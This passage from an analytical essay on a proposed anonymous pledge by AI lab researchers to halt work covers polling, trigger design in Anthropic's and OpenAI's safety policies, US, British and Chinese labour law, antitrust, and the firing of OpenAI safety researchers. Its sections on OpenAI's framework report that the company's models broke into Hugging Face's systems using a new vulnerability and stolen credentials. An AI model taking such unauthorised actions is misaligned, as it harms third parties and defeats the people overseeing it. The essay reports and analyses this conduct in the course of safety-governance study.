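| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Whether AI development should slow or stop | Slow down; very few wanted to stop it completely |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The difference between the 72% and the 64% does not show that concern fell, because the two polls asked different questions and the older one reported on voters rather than all adults. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviewed earlier surveys and found that worry had tended to rise in those that repeated the same question over several years.

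Neither poll can show the letter's effect. The CBS interviews began a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. His post had over 110 million views. The Hugging Face breach and Amodei's call for a slowdown were also recent news. The pollsters' write-ups don't mention any question about the letter. Most people in the August focus groups hadn't heard of the breach, so probably even fewer had heard of a petition.

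The polls are more useful for judging what a count of researchers could still change. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Majorities this large leave fewer people to persuade, but a pledge might make the issue matter more to people who already agree, for example when they vote. So far, neither party has much to gain from the issue, since 39% of adults trust neither of them to handle AI well.

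CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. Many people therefore want AI to slow down but also want America to stay ahead. The pledge requires signatures from every lab, including the Chinese ones, which makes it hard to trigger but addresses this concern. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that China would carry on if America restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A pledge that covered only American labs would be harder to defend to them.

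### An experiment on the tally itself

None of these experiments used an anonymous count of people who would act only if others did. Such a test would be fairly cheap to run on the public. Each participant would read one short news report about AI lab staff, chosen at random:

- A control version describes the labs and doesn't mention what staff think.
- In the poll version, 125 staff say anonymously that they are seriously worried.
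- In the letter version, 125 staff sign a public request for a slowdown.
- In the pledge version, 125 staff secretly promise to stop work for three months if enough people at every lab promise the same.
- In the walkout version, 125 staff have stopped work.

All participants would then estimate what share of lab staff are worried and how dangerous AI is, and say whether they support a particular law. Comparing responses to the pledge and the letter would test the proposal's claim that a pledge is the stronger statement. Another version, in which worried researchers simply keep working, would show whether that reassures people.

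Some readers of the pledge version should see a count of 27 instead of 125, since a low count might leave people less worried than no count at all. Others should learn how many people work at the lab, or that the trigger is very unlikely to be met. If readers are just as impressed by a pledge that will almost certainly never trigger, the count could sway the public while giving them little reason to change their minds. Another group should read the company's reply that 98% of its staff haven't signed, because people would certainly hear it outside the experiment.

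In the Belgian study, politicians' ratings of their intention to act had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. If the public's answers varied as much, detecting a difference of 0.4 points between two versions would take about 750 people per version. The difference between a pledge and a letter could easily be half that size, and detecting it would take about 3,000 people per version, which an online panel could supply.

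Officials are much harder to recruit. Wouters and Walgrave cite a study of legislators in 15 countries in which response rates ranged from 13% to 43%. Their solution was to show each politician two reports and compare the answers, which gave a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Splitting the same politicians into two groups and showing each group one report would have given a margin of about 0.7, too large to detect any of the effects they found. The same method would work for a letter and a pledge, though politicians who see both may guess what the researchers are testing. Legislative aides would be easier to reach and probably write many of the briefings that legislators read. The researchers should tell all participants that the numbers are invented, as Wouters and Walgrave did, so that a false count of 27 doesn't end up in a briefing about a real pledge.

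## How trigger conditions fail

If a pledge has an event trigger, such as a company abandoning a safety promise, someone has to decide whether the event has happened, often with incomplete information and while the company disputes it. The best record of how this works in AI comes from the companies, which have written event triggers into their safety policies since 2023.

### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies and later joined Anthropic, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire. It also promises to delay releasing or developing the model, if necessary, until the safeguards are ready.

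His worked example is about chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model whose advice would give someone without deep expertise more than, say, a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. That person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. A company with such a model could release it only if determined users reliably couldn't get this advice from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A company that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

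Even with these numbers, nobody can directly measure whether a model has crossed the tripwire, because the ideal experiment would have novices make and release a real weapon. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may have memorised similar questions, or may still be little use in a laboratory. It is therefore much easier to show that a model is well short of the tripwire than that it has crossed it. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards as soon as tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

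### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set in place in time.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a strong case that its models carried little risk of helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, because its models passed most of the quick tests and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results (Anthropic, 2026). By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that its own uncertainty made it harder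 to persuade anyone else to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards but moved the most demanding measures into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it would not commit to following alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

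Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought the company couldn't achieve that in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. He wanted to change the policy well before that point, because abandoning the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

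He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is probably the most useful part of his account for anyone drafting a pledge, because the more people stand to lose if a trigger is met, the more reason they have to judge that it hasn't been.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but concluded that it was better for the company to be honest than to maintain a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their defence of the new policy is reasonable, but it implies that the old trigger was never a reliable guide to what Anthropic would do.

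### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ranks models by how dangerous their capabilities are. Under the original version, OpenAI could not develop a model further if its risk was still "Critical", the highest level, after safeguards. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached this level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

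ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes the two-part definition. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

In July, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability, then used stolen credentials and other exploits to get into Hugging Face's systems, as Nolan reported. One break-in doesn't meet the definition's requirement of "many". The models carried out the attack from beginning to end, which would meet the other part of the definition if Hugging Face was a hardened target and the strategy was novel. Honest experts could read the same logs and disagree about both conditions.

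No outsider had the authority to decide whether the models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI said in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that it would take its findings to its own Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group. By 29 July, the company had not confirmed either way, though it had deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a different model still in development. It stressed that the assessment was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

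OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, which started ten days after the announcement. A vice president, Amelia Glaese, said the affected work would stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

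OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and two days later the company began releasing it to selected customers. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, so it evidently hadn't placed the July models there. The release may well have complied with the framework, since the original rule depended on how much risk remained after safeguards, but anyone who expected "Critical" to mean a long halt would have been wrong.

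### The same failures in a pledge by individuals

Vague wording would hurt pledgers more than companies, because many pledgers have to interpret it the same way. Suppose 120 people at a lab have promised to stop work if their company "seriously weakens" its safety policy, on the understanding that at least 100 will stop together. If a quarter of them think the latest change isn't serious, only 90 will stop, fewer than the 100 needed.

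Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to remove this kind of vagueness after the fact. They turned eight promises that AI companies made from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies, with an average of 53%. Some questions were still vague, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The researchers used only published information, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it hadn't disclosed what it did. They recommend stating in advance what evidence would show that a company has kept a promise. Pledgers could likewise state in advance what evidence would show that a company has broken one.

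An outsider should decide whether a pledge's trigger has been met, and people should know who that is before they sign. Signers who would lose a lot by walking out are under the same pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. The organisers may have the opposite bias, since they built the site in the hope of a halt.

An individual's pledge has an advantage over a company's policy because it is harder to rewrite. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but one engineer can't edit a sentence that hundreds of others have signed. She can revoke her pledge, though, which has much the same effect for her. A pledge that refers to a company's policy also changes whenever the company revises that policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions issued after version 3.0 and by 8 July. Version 3.0 removed a threshold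 for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, so a pledge tied to that threshold would have lost its trigger. Organisers should copy the words they care about into the pledge, or at least name the version.

Anthropic's earlier revisions show how a promise can weaken without an obvious moment to object. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can replicate themselves into a "checkpoint". Reaching it called for more testing and preparation but no longer automatically required stricter safeguards. Anthropic also raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided they didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons were good.

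A trigger can catch this kind of drift if the judge compares each new policy with a fixed starting point instead of the previous version. Suppose a company weakens its policy by 10% at each revision. A trigger that requires a 25% cut in a single revision never takes effect, but one based on the total change takes effect at the third revision, when the policy is 27% weaker than the original. Nobody can measure a safety policy this precisely, but a judge can compare it with the original clause by clause.

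A rival's conduct can also become an excuse for not keeping a pledge. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exemption to cover a competitor being about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If a pledge released signers whenever a rival was close behind, they would almost always be free to ignore it, because the leading models are only months apart. The every-lab condition in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* avoids this problem only for the labs on its list. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

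Finally, a trigger may raise a false alarm. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 on ambiguous evidence because the safeguards weren't very burdensome, but a walkout would be. Suppose a trigger covers ten model releases, one of which is dangerous. It detects the dangerous one 90% of the time and wrongly flags each of the others 10% of the time. On average, it produces 0.9 real alarms and 0.9 false ones, so half the walkouts would be over models that weren't dangerous. After a false alarm, fewer people would probably join the next walkout, and officials would take it less seriously. Karnofsky worries that even a company that slowed down alone on ambiguous evidence would seem to be "crying wolf".

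Organisers also shouldn't rely on press reports. ITPro reported in a headline that Astra had passed a "critical threshold", when OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI later classified the model as Critical, but anyone who had walked out because of the headline would have gone weeks without pay while the question was still open.

### A trigger that comes too late

Waiting for certainty makes a walkout less effective, because a walkout slows research less as AI does more of it. Anthropic's remaining threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If its staff promised to stop work when a model reached that threshold, they would walk out when the company needed them less than before.

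Research at the labs is already partly automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

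The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much work Claude led. Both companies still rely on people to supervise. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

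To estimate roughly how automation could affect a walkout, suppose 30% of a lab's researchers stop work for 90 days while AI-led work continues.

| Share of research that people lead | Progress lost in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 27 days' worth |
| 74% | About 20 days' worth |
| 25% | About 7 days' worth |

The middle row uses Anthropic's August figure. The real loss could be smaller if the lab reassigned its AI systems to the missing people's projects. It could also be much larger, because people supervise Claude's work and some of its projects might stop without them. If researchers spend their time only on what AI can't do, losing 30% of them could hurt more than it used to.

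Astral Codex Ten calls good AI researchers nearly irreplaceable, but argues that automation could start making them obsolete as soon as 2027. Their high pay is decent evidence that they still have leverage, but it is little help in predicting how long they will keep it. Pledgers would therefore do better to choose a trigger that could occur in the next few months, such as a company missing a deadline, than a capability that might arrive in three years.

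### Turning a vague trigger into a usable one

One demand Astral Codex Ten suggests is that companies keep their September promises by hiring independent evaluators with employee-level access by a certain date. A first draft of a pledge might be "I will stop capability work if my company breaks its promise about outside evaluators". This leaves open what counts as breaking the promise, when, and who decides. The version below specifies all three, using invented dates and numbers.

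| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | On 31 March 2027, no outside evaluator has a signed public statement saying that at least two of its staff have had the same access as the company's own safety researchers, including to unreleased models, for the past 30 days. |
| Judge | A named retired judge, or a named substitute if she is unavailable. Neither has worked for an AI company or owns shares in one. |
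| Deadline | The judge publishes her ruling by 14 April. |
| Duty | If she finds that the event has happened and at least 100 people at the company have signed, they do no capability work from 19 April to 18 May. |
| Disputes | The company and the signers may send evidence until 7 April. The judge decides only whether a statement exists, is genuine and covers the required access. If nobody rules in time, the event counts as having happened only if no evaluator has published a statement. |
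| Expiry | If the duty hasn't arisen by 14 April, the pledge ends. Any later date or new wording needs new signatures. |

The judge doesn't have to decide how dangerous a model is, which is where both Anthropic and OpenAI ran into trouble. A missing document triggers the walkout, so the company can't prevent it by keeping quiet. Letting the evaluators in would prevent it, and that is what the signers want. Because the dates are fixed, signers can plan for a month without pay and know that nobody will hold them to an old promise in 2029.

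But a precise condition also lets the employer work out the least it has to do. The company could admit two evaluators on 1 March, wait for their statement and send them home on 1 April. It could also pick an evaluator that needs its business and is unlikely to complain. Karnofsky warns that people who find a safety rule unreasonable may satisfy its letter rather than its spirit, and an employer facing a walkout would have good reason to do the same. Organisers could close these gaps by requiring six months of access and listing acceptable evaluators, but each extra condition gives some researchers another reason not to sign.

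A precise trigger also misses anything the people who wrote it didn't foresee. If OpenAI had given evaluators full access last spring, this pledge would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Organisers could let two-thirds of the signers vote to treat another event as a trigger, but that would bring back the arguments over what counts as serious. They would also have to hold the vote without exposing anyone.

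A series of short pledges, each about one event and lasting a few months, seems better than one long pledge meant to cover everything. If the company sent its evaluators home on 1 April, the next pledge could require them to stay until September.

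## Risks for signers, companies and organisers

Under the sample pledge about outside evaluators, signers would do no capability work for a month, but they could either stay at home or come in and refuse certain tasks. In the United States, that choice could determine whether their employer can lawfully fire them.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act gives private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and employers may not punish it. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists without a union walked out of a Baltimore factory on a bitterly cold day when the furnace was broken, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled that the firings were illegal, whether or not walking out was a sensible decision.

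The Act doesn't cover supervisors. It lists twelve powers, including hiring, promoting, assigning and disciplining people. Anyone who uses independent judgment in exercising even one of them on the employer's behalf counts as a supervisor, whatever her job title. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, soon after the Supreme Court allowed foremen at the carmaker Packard to unionise. Congress thought employers needed the loyalty of the people who ran their workforces. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Court also excluded managers who shape company policy.

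A research lead who assigns work to four engineers, or a scientist who helps decide which models to build, might therefore have no legal protection. This is a problem for Scott Alexander's November argument that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to quit. Such researchers are among the least likely to be protected, though they may also need protection least. An ordinary engineer is probably protected but is easier to replace.

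The stoppage must also concern the signers' interests as employees. A stoppage over a risk to humanity probably wouldn't qualify, unlike one over a freezing factory. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected leaflets about the minimum wage and a state constitution, but warned that activity too weakly linked to employees' interests would not be protected. In 2008, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, advised that employers may apply ordinary attendance rules to people who leave work for political advocacy, even if the issue affects their jobs. Criticising an employer's product can also be unprotected. In 1953, the Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute with the company.

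Alexander suggests that staff campaign on the automation of their own jobs, which is a sensible way to link the campaign to their employment. The May proposal's draft contains no demands on the employer, and its stated purpose is to slow AI. Demanding severance pay before AI replaces researchers would be much safer legally, but officials would learn very little about the risk of catastrophe from 125 signatures for severance pay. Asking for protection against retaliation for raising safety concerns might be a reasonable compromise.

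The May proposal would let signers come to work as usual and refuse everything except safety projects. This is the least protected option, though it looks the mildest. The Board has held since *Elk Lumber* (1950) that employees can withdraw all their labour but can't stay on the payroll while choosing which parts of the job to do. An engineer who stays at home for a month as part of a protected strike therefore has a better legal position than a colleague who comes to work but declines to train one model. A plan of repeated short strikes can also lose protection, so organisers are safer basing each pledge in a series on a separate dispute.

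A company may tolerate a refusal that it could lawfully punish. A commenter in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, guesses that someone who refused capability work would usually keep her job but lose influence and feel socially uncomfortable. The commenter thinks the company would rather have a less useful employee than create a martyr. That seems plausible when one person refuses, but less so if 100 people refuse at once.

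### Replacement, lost pay and weak penalties

Strikers can lose their positions even when the law protects their strike. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. A replaced striker remains an employee, and once she offers to return, she has a claim to the next suitable vacancy unless she has found an equivalent job. An employer whose illegal conduct caused the strike must take the strikers back, even if it has to dismiss their replacements. A lab would struggle to hire 100 researchers in a month, although AI systems could cover some of the work.

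A company that breaks the law pays little for it. Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, writes in Deccan Herald that employers can delay union recognition for months or years, and that the penalties for illegal firings are "so weak that they are nearly nonexistent". The Board can order the company to reinstate a fired employee and pay her lost wages, minus whatever she earned elsewhere, but it can't impose a fine. If an engineer on $600,000 a year found an equally well-paid job after two months, the company would owe her about $100,000.

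For signers, the effect of a strike on their shares may matter more than lost wages. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first vesting date, and left with no equity. Whether a month on strike delays vesting depends on the terms of the share plan, so signers may want to read them before they pledge.

Alexander's main claims about labour law hold up fairly well, with some exceptions:

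| Alexander's claim | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Two employees acting together are enough | Largely right, but their aim must concern their work, and the Act excludes supervisors |
| A company can't fire people for striking over workplace conditions | Right if they stop work completely |
| A company can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled | It can replace them, but they keep a claim to later vacancies |
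| Staff could jointly refuse to build a "looped transformer" | Unprotected if they carry on with the rest of their work |
| An official union needs the support of a majority of workers in a ballot | It needs a majority of the votes cast |

Two California laws add a little protection, though neither gives anyone a right to stop work. One bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control their employees' political activity. The other, SB 53, a 2025 law, protects some safety staff at frontier labs who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

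### Visas, Britain and China

An H-1B visa lets a skilled foreigner work for an employer that has sponsored her. If she loses her job, she normally has up to 60 days, or until her authorised stay ends if that is sooner, to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

For a signer on a work visa, refusing only part of her work is riskier than striking. Federal regulations provide that taking part in a strike doesn't in itself violate her status, though it doesn't extend her stay either. The company could lawfully fire her for a partial refusal, which would start her 60-day grace period.

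An employer that wants to sponsor an H-1B worker must declare that there is no strike in that occupation at that workplace, which prevents labs from using new H-1B workers as strikebreakers. But if the every-lab condition led researchers to strike at every American frontier lab, none of the labs could truthfully make the declaration. An engineer on an H-1B visa who lost her job might then have to find a sponsor in another part of the industry.

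In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a union has to ballot its members before calling a strike and then give the employer ten days' notice. Under changes that took effect in February 2026, a successful ballot is valid for twelve months. Parliament has also legislated to repeal the rule that at least half of eligible voters must take part, but ministers will decide when the repeal takes effect. The dispute has to be wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or the allocation of work, and staff can't strike in support of workers at another company.

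DeepMind's London staff couldn't safely walk out on the day a pledge triggered. If any participant belonged to a union that hadn't authorised the walkout, it would count as unofficial action, and anyone fired for taking part would ordinarily have no claim for unfair dismissal. But a British union can ballot for "action short of a strike", so staff who refuse only capability work are easier to protect in London than in San Francisco. The employer could still refuse to accept partial work and withhold all pay. Organisers would need a separate British version of the pledge, timed to follow a ballot.

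China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, and the only legal unions belong to the official federation. An engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek who joined a walkout would have no equivalent of protected concerted activity. Even signing could be dangerous, because she would be giving her name and employer to a foreign website that organised stoppages in a strategic industry. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand over their passports.

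Chinese programmers have protested together before. In 2019, thousands of them protested on GitHub, a site for sharing code, against working from 9am to 9pm six days a week, and several Chinese browsers blocked the page. But they could take part anonymously and were complaining about their hours. Signing a pledge takes much more courage in Hangzhou than in California, even if both signatures count the same.

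### What happened to three researchers at OpenAI

A recent leak investigation at OpenAI shows how far a lab will go to investigate its staff. The company began looking for a leak after The Information published a story about the design of its Astra model on 1 September. Security staff called Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, Hindustan Times reported. The security staff saw that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

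Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access and had opened a sensitive message by mistake.

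Alexander wrote in November that the accusations of leaking "now seem to be false", and that OpenAI had most likely fired people close to the leak to make a point. News reports support some of this: all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, Greenblatt denies being the source, and no published evidence shows that any of them leaked. But OpenAI hasn't withdrawn its accusations, which went beyond leaking. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said each had violated its policies more than once. OpenAI hasn't published its findings, so Alexander's version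 is possible but unproven.

OpenAI had some reason to worry about its secrets. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In 2024, according to the same article, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed.

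People organising a pledge would probably also use Signal, talk to outsiders and delete their messages. If a company fired a signer for doing these things, she would first have to persuade the Labor Board that her protected activity was one of the reasons. The company could still win by proving that it would have fired her anyway, which would be much easier if she had broken a rule on confidential information. Signers would therefore be safer if they avoided using work devices to organise and kept company files out of their conversations. Korbak said that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which would include whoever runs a pledge site.

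### What a count could do to a company

A tally could penalise the lab whose staff speak most freely. Suppose 40% of researchers at each of two labs are worried, but a fifth of the worried researchers sign at the more tolerant lab and only a twentieth at the other. The published shares are 8% and 2%, and a newspaper reports that the first lab has four times as many alarmed staff. Its executives might reasonably conclude that tolerance was a mistake. Almost half of the first day's signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic, so Anthropic could easily be the company that suffers. Hiding the labs' names helps only until someone works out which figures belong to which lab.

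Investors would also read the tally. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that Anthropic was going public that day, and OpenAI had been planning its own offering. US companies selling shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, and a pledge close to its threshold might be one of them. If investors thought a $2 trillion company had a 2% chance of a walkout that would reduce its value by 5%, the expected loss would be $2 billion, enough for executives to take an interest in who was signing.

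Staff also own shares, so a halt would cost them money through both their jobs and their shareholdings. A stock market listing may eventually make it easier for them to sign a pledge, since employees can usually sell their shares after a waiting period, often of about six months. Those who have sold enough shares to live on have less to fear from losing their jobs.

A published count also gives management time to react. If a lab has 103 signers and the threshold is 100, four withdrawals would keep the pledge from triggering. Because the names are secret, the company might have to offer retention bonuses to everyone who seemed likely to have signed. Paying $1 million each to 400 researchers would cost $400 million, or 0.02% of a $2 trillion valuation. US law offers some protection, because *NLRB v. Exchange Parts* (1964) bars employers from granting benefits to discourage employees from organising.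 But a lab that already pays very large bonuses could easily claim another motive.

Signers would find a promotion harder to challenge, and one who becomes a team leader may lose her legal protection. Management could also move suspected signers to safety projects before the pledge is triggered, leaving them no capability work to stop. The tally would stay the same, but the walkout would delay less research.

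Companies might also try to reduce the count without making their models any safer. Public pressure tends to reward safety work that looks good, which often isn't the technical work that reduces the danger most. A lab worried about its count could rename teams, hold reassuring meetings and hire people who are unlikely to object. Organisers could discourage this by publishing facts about conduct alongside the count, such as whether outside evaluators have access.

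### How a count could help executives

A chief executive who wants to slow down has to explain why to investors, the board and ambitious colleagues. *Pacing the Frontier* described each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, in the text thezvi reproduced. An executive could use a count of 300 pledges to argue that racing ahead is also a commercial risk, because the company might lose the people who build its models. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, but a financial argument would probably persuade more investors.

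The count would also be useful in talks with rivals. Altman has said that OpenAI is willing to slow down alongside other labs, and a rival would have more reason to believe him if his own researchers were ready to stop. This works only if the pledge comes from the staff. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers from controlling or financing employees' labour organisations, so a sympathetic executive can't safely pay for one. The ban could also cover an "OpenAI Research Council" (a name Alexander suggests for staff who find "union" too adversarial) if the company set it up and it bargained over working conditions. An executive can still say publicly that staff are free to sign.

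### Antitrust and joint slowdowns

Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed together to pause AI development, according to two people cited in a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by two labs not to train larger models for six months could look like an agreement to restrict output. Criminal violations can bring up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines of $100 million or more for companies, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

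Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition was dangerous, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. In 1969, the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. The labs would have a much better motive than the carmakers, but they too would be competitors agreeing to hold back a technology.

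The antitrust risk is easy to exaggerate, because no court has ruled on a temporary halt intended to prevent a catastrophe, and a judge might treat a narrow safety standard more favourably than a general slowdown. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan, though its answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. The surest solution is a law that requires everyone to slow down or permits them to agree to do so, and companies are free to lobby for one together. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing lists five elements he thinks AI legislation should include.

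Antitrust law gives workers more freedom to coordinate than companies. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour "is not a commodity", and later law protects disputes among people in the same industry even if they work for different employers. Under *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), a union is exempt as long as it pursues its own interests and doesn't combine with "non-labor groups". Alexander is therefore broadly right that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could coordinate in ways their employers can't.

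The exemption weakens when an employer becomes involved. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union lost it by helping local manufacturers and contractors shut out competitors. Under *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union can also lose it by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman had asked OpenAI's staff to obtain the strike promise in Alexander's looped-transformer example, a court might see an agreement between companies made through their employees. Alexander acknowledges that the example may be on the border of legality.

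Executives should therefore stay off the list, even though Anthropic's chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Asking the government for help is lawful lobbying, but antitrust lawyers worry about executives promising to halt work if their rivals do the same. Self-employed contractors also pose an antitrust risk. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against about 100 independent lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

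It is less clear whether researchers who stop work for humanity's sake are pursuing their own interests, as *Hutcheson* requires. Alexander says that strikers whose cause is unrelated to the workplace lose only their protection from being fired, but their claim to the antitrust exemption might also be weaker. Tying the pledge to job security would strengthen their claim to both protections. Either way, the government would be very unlikely to prosecute engineers for stopping work.

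Unions also can't put pressure on a neutral company to hurt another. In 1982, the Supreme Court ruled against American dockworkers who had refused to unload Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their motive was political. A union could therefore call a strike over Google's own models, but not one to make Google stop supplying chips to Anthropic.

### Whether worried staff should leave

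The law matters most to people who want to keep their jobs, but some critics think they should quit. In *Against SURA*, Alexander argues against the view that worried employees should quit regardless of their role or how their company compares with its rivals. He supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C covers everything else, and it depends partly on labs employing people who take the danger seriously. By this argument, telling those people to leave slightly improves the odds of a pause but badly damages the fallback.

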